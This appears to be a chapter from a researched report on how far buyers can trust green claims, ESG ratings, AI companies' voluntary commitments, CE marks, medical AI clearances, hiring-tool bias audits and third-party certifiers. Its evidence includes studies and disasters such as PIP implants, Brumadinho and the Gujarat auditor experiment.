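The European Commission paid consultants to find out how reliable environmental claims are, such as the word "natural" on a bottle. For *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), assessors screened a random selection of 1,305 products and services and 1,616 advertisements in 15 countries. They found an explicit environmental claim, in words or a logo, on 35% of them, and at least one claim that seemed potentially misleading on 23%.

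Lawyers then spent about a day on each of 150 claims, checking whether it was clear, whether it was accurate, and whether the company could back it up. A claim that failed any one of these tests counted as misleading, and 80 did. Of those, 31 failed all three tests, while another 12 were accurate and supported but too vague to count as clear. The lawyers' research often changed the earlier assessment. For example, one assessor had accepted a claim that shoes were made of "eco-leather", but the lawyer knew that Italian rules reserve the term for leather from animals and that these shoes were synthetic.

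The lawyers had no emissions data for these products, so they tested whether a careful reader could verify a claim and usually did not test whether the product was good for the environment. The sample was not random, because the study gave priority to claims that the first assessors had already found misleading. McGuinn and colleagues warned that the study did not support statistical conclusions about particular countries or products.

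The European Commission's *Green claims*, a web page about a proposed law, omits that warning. It states that 53% of green claims give vague, misleading or unfounded information, as if the 150 claims were typical. It also states that 40% have no supporting evidence, but in most of the cases the lawyers marked down, the company had supplied some evidence and the lawyers found it incomplete or unconvincing. Public bodies, as well as vendors, can make a true figure misleading by repeating it without its scope.

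### The EU's new rules on green claims

A stricter EU law, the directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, took effect on 27 September 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). It bars companies from selling products with generic claims such as "eco-friendly" or "green" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Specific claims remain legal if they are true. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a company may say on the package that it made the packaging entirely with renewable energy.

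The directive also restricts labels that companies design for themselves. A sustainability label must now come from a public authority or be based on a certification scheme in which an independent third party monitors compliance. Almost half of the 230 ecolabels in the EU had very weak verification or none, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group.

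In March 2023 the Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, under which an accredited verifier would have checked companies' evidence for explicit claims like "30% recycled plastic". In June 2025, shortly before the last round of negotiations, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the talks stopped. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, points out that companies may no longer make unfounded claims but still have no clear way to prove that a claim is true.

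The new directive may push companies to make claims specific enough for others to test. But it protects consumers, not business customers, so it does not stop a software vendor from designing its own "responsible AI" badge and showing it to a hospital.

### Why raters disagree about the same company

Instead of reading sustainability reports, investors can buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. If these ratings measured the same quality, they should roughly agree. According to MIT Sloan, an early version of a study by three of its researchers found an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ESG ratings, compared with about 0.99 between credit ratings from the two largest credit rating agencies.

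The final version of *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) covers six rating agencies and divides their disagreement into three sources. Scope is what a rater includes. For example, one counts a company's lobbying and another ignores it. Weight is how much each item matters in the total. Measurement is how a rater scores an item that both include. For the treatment of workers, one might use staff turnover and another the number of lawsuits. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

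Agencies disagree mostly because they record different things when they look at the same item in the same company, so an investor who reweighted an agency's scores to reflect different priorities would remove little of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well on the separate items, so a rating with many categories may contain less independent information than it appears to.

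Credit raters agree partly because they all predict the same event, a failure to repay a debt, and can later see whether it happened. ESG raters and raters of AI companies have no such event to predict. That may be one reason two transparency scoring systems could give xAI scores of 14% and about 80%.

### AI companies' promises to the White House

Writers on AI have adapted the term "greenwashing" to "AI washing", which usually means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or how well it works. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a combined $400,000 for claims of this kind. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) also applies the term to conduct, when a company publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. This is the same practice as decoupling, but the paper offers only a classification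 and no data on how common the practice is.

A 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in a model's abilities as progress in safety. They compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability and found that scores on several of the benchmarks rose almost in step with ability. A developer could therefore report a better score on such a benchmark each year without doing any safety work.

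*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest AI equivalent to the research on Responsible Care. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting models from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it promised. Two people scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with the other authors.

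The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Scores were lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from theft. The average for that commitment was about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published, and seven of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke about half their promises. A company that had excellent security but kept quiet about it would score zero on security. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%.

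High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues knew about the encryption problem, but the commitment did not define what protecting children required, so they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

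King and Lenox compared companies' promises with the amount of chemicals they released. Wang and colleagues compared promises with the companies' own later statements, which is a weaker test. Their study can show that outsiders have no evidence of a promised action, but it can't detect decoupling when a company claims to follow a practice but doesn't.

The scores fit one finding from the environmental research. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Outsiders scrutinize those six far more, which may have made them more open. But the commitments also suited them better, since several of the other signatories mostly don't develop their own models.

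### Where the comparison with pollution holds

The situation that makes greenwashing possible also exists in AI. A vendor knows its product's faults and the buyer doesn't, and the vendor chooses which results to publish. In principle, a reader could apply Marquis and Toffel's railway calculation to a model card. If a developer publishes eight of its ten test results, and those eight tests cover only 40% of the expected harm, its score is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, which is worse than the railway's.

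A figure like the 60% would be hard to calculate for AI. Trucost could put a price on a tonne of each pollutant, using published research on what it costs society. No agreed figure exists for the harm from a model that helps a novice with virology, or for how that harm compares with a thousand unfair rejections by hiring software. Two careful analysts could therefore give the same model card very different scores for selective disclosure, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

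Some software claims can be tested against what the software does. A researcher can run an app, record what data it sends and to whom, and compare the results with its privacy policy. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) cites a 2020 study that did this and found that up to 42.4% of apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. Brackin's own method uses only the policy text, checking for promises that the same document undermines elsewhere, such as "we do not sell your personal information" followed by a passage about sharing it with advertisers. Of 123 company policies collected in 2026, 12% were judged to contain at least one such promise. AI models made those judgements and no human expert has checked them, so the figure is tentative. Any buyer can still read a vendor's document in the same way.

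The comparison with AI is weakest for disasters. King and Lenox measured routine chemical releases, which every plant has every year, and left out accidents because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. Suppose one AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the riskier developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the safer one has a 99% chance. The safer developer is only about 1.1 times as likely to have a clean decade, although its yearly risk is a tenth of the other's. Nobody will get even that much evidence, because developers replace their models within months.

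Common harms are much easier to study than rare ones. If hiring software rejects 52% of 10,000 older applicants and 50% of 10,000 equally qualified younger ones, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and a single large employer might collect that many applications in a year. But researchers usually lack access to the data. They could test Responsible Care because the law required every large plant to report its releases, including plants whose owners had promised nothing. Vendors and their customers mostly keep the rejection rates of hiring software to themselves, and some have never calculated them.

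## Checking self-declared conformity against independent results

Independent testers have checked how reliable compliance statements were for some products. They have bought CE-marked goods and had laboratories test them, and they have run a vendor's model on the records of past patients. Readers can use such results to work out a statement's track record, meaning how products that carry it have performed in independent tests.

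To judge a compliance statement by its track record, readers need to compare the failure rate of products that carry it with the rate for all products. In the invented market for CV-sorting software, only this comparison could show a buyer that the self-declaration was almost worthless. Testers should therefore run the same test on products with and without the statement, and choose both groups in the same way. This is hard to do for the CE mark, because the law requires it on all products of certain kinds. The nearest substitute is to compare products that only the manufacturer has checked with products that an outside body has certified.

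When products with a statement do badly, the reason also matters. The company may have made a false claim, or a true claim that covers less than buyers assumed. An authority may also have failed to use its power to catch false claims. Careful reading protects buyers from misjudging what a claim covers, but not from a false claim.

### CE-marked goods in the laboratory

Manufacturers of most everyday goods apply the CE mark themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) warned that buyers can't assume a toy car or bicycle helmet with the mark is safe. About 800 products a year had to be withdrawn from the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of products on sale.

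Laboratory tests do give a failure rate. In June, the European Commission (2026) reported on 74 gas barbecues, stoves and camping cookers that authorities in 13 countries had bought in shops and online. Of these, 54 (73%) failed, 23 because of missing documents or markings and 31 (42% of the sample) because of performance problems, most often with safety at high temperatures.

These failures count against outside approval as well as self-declaration. EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of a mass-produced gas appliance, so an outsider should have approved each model before it went on sale. But a manufacturer can still build cookers that differ from the approved design, or sell cookers without having the design examined.

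The EU's limits on hazardous substances in electronics are a purer case of self-declaration, because the manufacturer does the checking alone. *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* describes a campaign in which 91 of 173 gadgets (53%) failed. Of the failures, 41 had problems with their markings or documents. The other 50, or 29% of the sample, had nothing wrong with their paperwork but failed in the laboratory. The manufacturers' claims about those 50 were false, and no buyer could have discovered this by inspecting the mark.

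None of these percentages describes the whole European market. In a 2022 report on joint product testing, the European Commission explained that authorities usually choose samples by risk, so the results do not give "a statistically solid picture". For example, suppose a market has 1,000 models of camping cooker. Little-known online sellers offer 100 of them, of which 70 are unsafe, and established brands offer the other 900, of which 27 are unsafe. Just under 10% of all the models are unsafe, but inspectors who test only the little-known sellers' models, where the risk is highest, will report a failure rate of about 70%.

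*Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*, from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, reports that 464 of 583 products tested in 2024–25 (80%) did not comply. The same caution applies to this figure, and the sample also included 75 products covered by general safety rules, which don't involve a CE mark.

### The testing industry's comparisons

The TIC Council, the international association of companies that sell testing and certification, had an accredited laboratory examine 120 electrical products bought in seven EU countries. According to BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU*, 85 of them (71%) failed to comply with the relevant standards. Intertek (2023), a testing company, concluded from the study that the number of non-compliant self-declared products seemed to be rising.

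The TIC Council's members would gain business if the EU required outside certification for more products, which is a reason to look closely at how the sponsor chose the products and what it inferred from them. The laboratory results can still be right, since an accredited laboratory can measure an electrical fault accurately whoever pays. But a sample of 120 is too small to establish a trend across the market. The 85 failures among self-declared products also don't show that certification would have prevented them, because showing that would require testing certified products in the same way.

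The British Safety Industry Federation (BSIF), a trade body for suppliers of protective equipment such as helmets and gloves, runs a register of suppliers and has published a comparison of roughly this kind. Its *New market surveillance data highlights widespread failures in PPE performance* reports that 82% of 88 products from unregistered suppliers failed its checks. In BSIF's *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026), 96% of products from registered suppliers passed. The 82% includes faults in documents and markings, while 43% of the unregistered suppliers' products failed a test of technical performance.

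If both samples were representative, registration would be a very strong signal. But BSIF did the comparison itself, and it runs the scheme and gains when buyers prefer registered suppliers. If it chose the unregistered products because they looked suspicious, that choice would explain part of the gap. Still, it would have to explain most of the gap to make registration useless. Even if unregistered products in general failed only a quarter as often as those in the sample, about 20% would fail, compared with 4% of those from registered suppliers.

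The comparison also can't show whether the register makes suppliers better or whether good suppliers are more likely to join. This matters more to a government considering compulsory registration than to a buyer, who can benefit from choosing a registered supplier either way. With the TRUSTe privacy seal, less trustworthy websites were more likely to join, so choosing a website with the seal would have left a buyer slightly worse off.

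Shoppers can learn more from a missing CE mark than from one that is present. After a campaign that tested radio-controlled toys for signal interference, the European Commission advised people not to buy toys without the mark. By then, authorities had banned the sale of 22 of the tested toys. The mark also helps authorities pursue the company responsible, if the contact details are real. But officials find false claims by buying and testing products one at a time, so they will never test most products on sale.

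### Published evidence for radiology software

Medical AI already carries the CE mark under the EU's rules for medical devices, so it offers early evidence of what buyers of AI can infer from the mark. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 CE-marked AI products that help radiologists interpret scans. They searched a medical database and vendors' websites for peer-reviewed studies of each product, and asked the vendors for more. They found none for 64 of the products.

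Vendors had self-declared the marks on 32 of the products, all in the lowest risk class. Another 53 were in a higher class, which requires a notified body to carry out an audit that covers validation results, among other things. The researchers couldn't establish the class of the remaining 15. They also found similar products in different classes, including software that detects blocked arteries in the brain, so a hospital comparing two such products might have been comparing a self-declared mark with an audited one.

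They sorted the studies into six levels. The first two cover whether the software works technically and how accurate it is on its own. From the third level up, studies test whether it changes a radiologist's diagnosis, the patient's treatment, the patient's health or the cost of care. An accurate product can still change none of these, for instance because radiologists would have noticed the same tumours without it.

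*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) repeated the review with 173 products on the market in March 2023. The last two columns cover the 85 products in both reviews.

| Best published evidence | All 100 products, 2020 | All 173 products, 2023 | The 85 products in 2020 | The same 85 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Technical performance or accuracy only | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
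| Effects on diagnosis, treatment, health or costs | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

Much of the improvement came from products that had been on sale for longer. On the simplest reading of the table, I calculate that about half of the 88 newly listed products had a published study in 2023, compared with 81% of the older ones. Hospitals that bought a product early therefore often did so before anyone had published evidence about it.

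The evidence did not become more independent. Vendors had no part in 49% of the studies in the first review and 45% of those added in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 16% of the added studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. The second review covers studies up to March 2023, and Antonissen and colleagues mention two large trials of AI in breast cancer screening that came out later.

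The lack of a published study doesn't show that a product is bad. The EU's current rules require a vendor to have clinical evidence before it can use the mark, but that evidence isn't public, so the auditor may have seen good results for a product with no published study. The reviews also don't show that products with published studies performed well, because both counted studies without grading the results. They do show that the mark was a poor predictor of whether a hospital could check a product's performance for itself. The main problem is the mark's scope. A vendor uses it to declare that a device meets the law, but many buyers want to know whether the device will help their patients.

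### Recalls of AI devices cleared in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before sale, so clearance is not a self-declaration. The review can still be narrow. Under the usual 510(k) route, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may have had little clinical testing, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

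In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them caused by diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

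Recalls are an imperfect measure of defects because someone has to notice a fault before a device is recalled. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their products may have been worse, or more hospitals may have used them and so had more chances to find faults. The study also missed faults that companies fixed with software updates they did not call recalls.

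A later study makes the link with clinical validation look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The raw numbers resemble the earlier finding:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
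| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

A reader can calculate a likelihood ratio from these numbers. Of the 860 devices without a recall, 492 (57%) had a clinical study, compared with 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%). The ratio is 0.57 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.9. A hospital that learned a device had a study could lower its estimated chance of a recall from 4.8% to 2.6%.

Some of that difference probably has other causes. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no safety reports had a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely.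 Both studies also drew on the same FDA list, so they aren't independent evidence.

The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices concerned how people used them, including not using the software as the manufacturer expected. A clearance covers a stated purpose, so a hospital can infer little from it about what will happen when staff use the device on other patients or at another point in their work.

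### Epic's sepsis model

A 2021 case shows how much a vendor's figures can differ from a customer's results. Epic, which sells electronic health record systems to hospitals, offered a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model. It had no FDA clearance, so they had to rely on Epic's figures or test it themselves.

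Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the model on 38,455 hospital stays and obtained an AUC of 0.63.

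At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have meant fewer missed cases and more false alarms, or the reverse, but would not have changed the AUC of 0.63.

The gap could exist even if Epic reported its figures accurately, because Epic had measured the model at other hospitals and used a different definition of sepsis. Timing also made a large difference, as another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, showed in 2024. When the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. That fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had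 ordered a blood culture. Once a doctor has ordered tests and treatment for sepsis, the patient's record reflects the doctor's suspicion, and the model can use that information. A figure that includes these later predictions may be accurate, but doctors need a warning before they suspect sepsis themselves.

Both studies come from one hospital system, and Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own patients, so the results are a poor guide to its current product. They do show that a buyer given any accuracy figure should ask which patients the vendor used for testing, how it defined the condition, and when the model made its prediction.

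### New York City's missing bias audits

For hiring software, the best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires ratios only for sex and for race or ethnicity, so a vendor whose software ranks older applicants lower could supply a compliant audit with no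 figures on age.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested how easily applicants could find these audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The search doesn't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. If the students found no audit for an employer, it may also be because the employer uses no such tool or posted its audit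 where they didn't look. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. In the theory of unravelling, companies with good results publish them, which pushes other companies to publish theirs. Here a company with a bad result had a strong reason to stay silent, and the law's scope was so vague that readers could take its silence to mean the law didn't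 apply.

### What the posted audits showed

Wright and colleagues analysed 13 distinct audit reports that employers had posted, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, because each audit contains many ratios and nine low ones could be spread over most of 13 reports. The later finding is also a reason not to exaggerate the effect of employers withholding audits, since many evidently posted audits with an unfavourable figure.

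A bigger difficulty is that 83% of the 116 audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 20 people applied without giving their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it had selected all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

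Some of the audits contained almost no information about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit based on little or none of its own hiring data. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, and a few auditors used randomly generated scores. Such an audit can comply with the law while providing no evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

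### What the city's inspectors missed

Employers had little reason to fear enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The New York State Comptroller examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

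The 17 violations are only potential, and several may concern the same company, so they don't show that over half of the 32 companies broke the law. If all 17 were real and included the agency's one finding, the agency caught about 6% of the violations in the documents it checked. That is lower than the hypothetical 10% chance of detection used earlier to estimate the deterrent effect of fines. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits, so the review could not have found employers that illegally posted nothing, and the 6% figure doesn't cover them.

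Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. By their account, the agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate all of the potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without waiting for complaints, and it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. So few complaints reached the agency, and it did so little checking, that it probably would not have found such evidence if it existed.

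The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has more money and staff, including a research division for complex investigations, and that automated decision-making is among the agency's priorities. Better enforcement could make more employers publish proper audits, but Local Law 144 still wouldn't forbid biased tools. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that number, although it may still be liable under other discrimination laws. Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

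## Judging an auditor's or certifier's signature

An outside auditor's signature should be better evidence than a vendor's own, because the auditor has less to gain from a false statement. How much better depends on who picks the auditor, who pays them and who decides what they see, and usually the company does all three. AI auditors don't yet have much track record, so the best evidence about signatures comes from audits of implants, dams, factories and chimney emissions, where a disaster or a second measurement has shown whether the auditor was right.

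### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants that perhaps 400,000 women around the world received. The implants carried the CE mark, and because they were a high-risk device, PIP needed a notified body's approval to use the mark. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. Under the procedure PIP chose, the notified body examined the design file and the factory's quality system but did not have to test finished implants.

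The approved design used a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, and according to the EU's Court of Justice it announced every visit and never inspected the business records or the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told investigators that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French inspectors found the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British government review in 2012 concluded that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness. Thousands of women had the implants removed.

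A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. Claims against TÜV Rheinland have had mixed results. A German patient argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown the auditor that PIP was not using the approved gel. The Court of Justice ruled in her case in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on any sign that a device might not comply. German courts rejected her claim. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent, and litigation over compensation continued after that. The company maintains that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it.

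Both positions could be right, since the rules required so little. TÜV Rheinland's approval was evidence that PIP's design and procedures were suitable, but patients took it as evidence about the implants in their bodies. The EU now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. An auditor of AI could make the same mistake by reading a vendor's procedure for bias testing without running the software.

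### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had needed an outside firm to declare the dam stable. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had signed the latest declaration in September 2018.

In this case the auditors had examined the kind of failure that later occurred, in which waterlogged waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning that the dam's strength exceeded the load on it by 9%. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote in an email that the dam might not pass, and that Vale would, as always, push the team against the wall and ask whether they would sign anyway.

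Prosecutors allege that Vale had replaced an earlier consultancy that would not certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD signed to protect its other contracts with Vale. TÜV SÜD denies that it is legally responsible for the collapse. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. The case later moved to the federal courts, and seven years after the collapse no criminal court had convicted anyone. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion in reparations. In 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle a US regulator's claim that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams.

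Someone who saw only the signed declaration would not have known about the 1.09. The declaration gave a yes instead of the number, and Vale could replace the firm that set the limit. The same thing can happen when an AI auditor reports that a vendor's error rate is "acceptable" without giving the rate or the limit.

### The Ali Enterprises factory fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many people inside. About three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers issues such as fire safety, child labour and working hours.

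RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate but relied on a Pakistani firm to inspect the factory. RINA's own staff reportedly never went there. Another organisation had accredited RINA, meaning that it had judged RINA competent to issue these certificates. The accreditor depended on RINA's procedures, RINA on the local firm's report, and foreign buyers on the certificate. The certificate's evidence about the exits apparently came from that one inspection, although the names of two international organisations made it look stronger.

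The fire was probably arson. In 2020 a Pakistani court sentenced two men to death for starting it over an extortion demand, and an appeal court upheld the sentences in 2023. No labour auditor could have foreseen an arson attack, but an auditor could have checked whether workers could escape a fire. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London that reconstructed the fire, concluded that basic safety measures would have saved many lives.

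Relatives of the dead have not won a court judgment against the certifier, RINA, which denies responsibility. Mediation with RINA ended in 2020 without a settlement. KiK, a German retailer and the factory's main customer, agreed in 2016 to pay $5.15 million in compensation. A German court dismissed a separate claim against KiK in 2019 because the claimants had sued too late.

### The Gujarat experiment

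The three disasters show how a signature can fail but not how often, because nobody investigates the certified dams that haven't collapsed. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the failure rate in an ordinary audit market and then changed the rules to see whether the rate would fall.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But factories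 paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 at random for a new system with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor.
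2. **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever the report said.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

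The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year the same engineers also took readings at some of those factories, without telling the auditors beforehand, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution under both systems. These rates, which follow from the study's estimates, cover all the pollutants measured:

| System | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Readings over the limit, according to back-checks |
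|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| New system | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Auditors under the old system were least accurate on airborne particles. They reported 7% of factories as over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. They placed 73% of factories just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. The auditors probably thought a reading just under the limit would attract less attention than a very low one.

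If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, we can calculate the likelihood ratio for a pass from these numbers. Under the old system, auditors passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, so the ratio was about 1.5, the same as for the invented assessor who skips half the tests. A pass lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14% of the violations, so the ratio was about 7 and a pass lowered the chance from 39% to 8%.

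Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the experiment. An otherwise honest firm may sign false reports when the market rewards them, which is a reason to ask about an auditor's incentives even if it has a good reputation.

Pollution at factories under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly over it had little reason to clean up. The average depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping these reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

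Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors who face back-checks but still need factories to rehire them will gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the tests, and a factory can offset a higher fee with a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for its effect.

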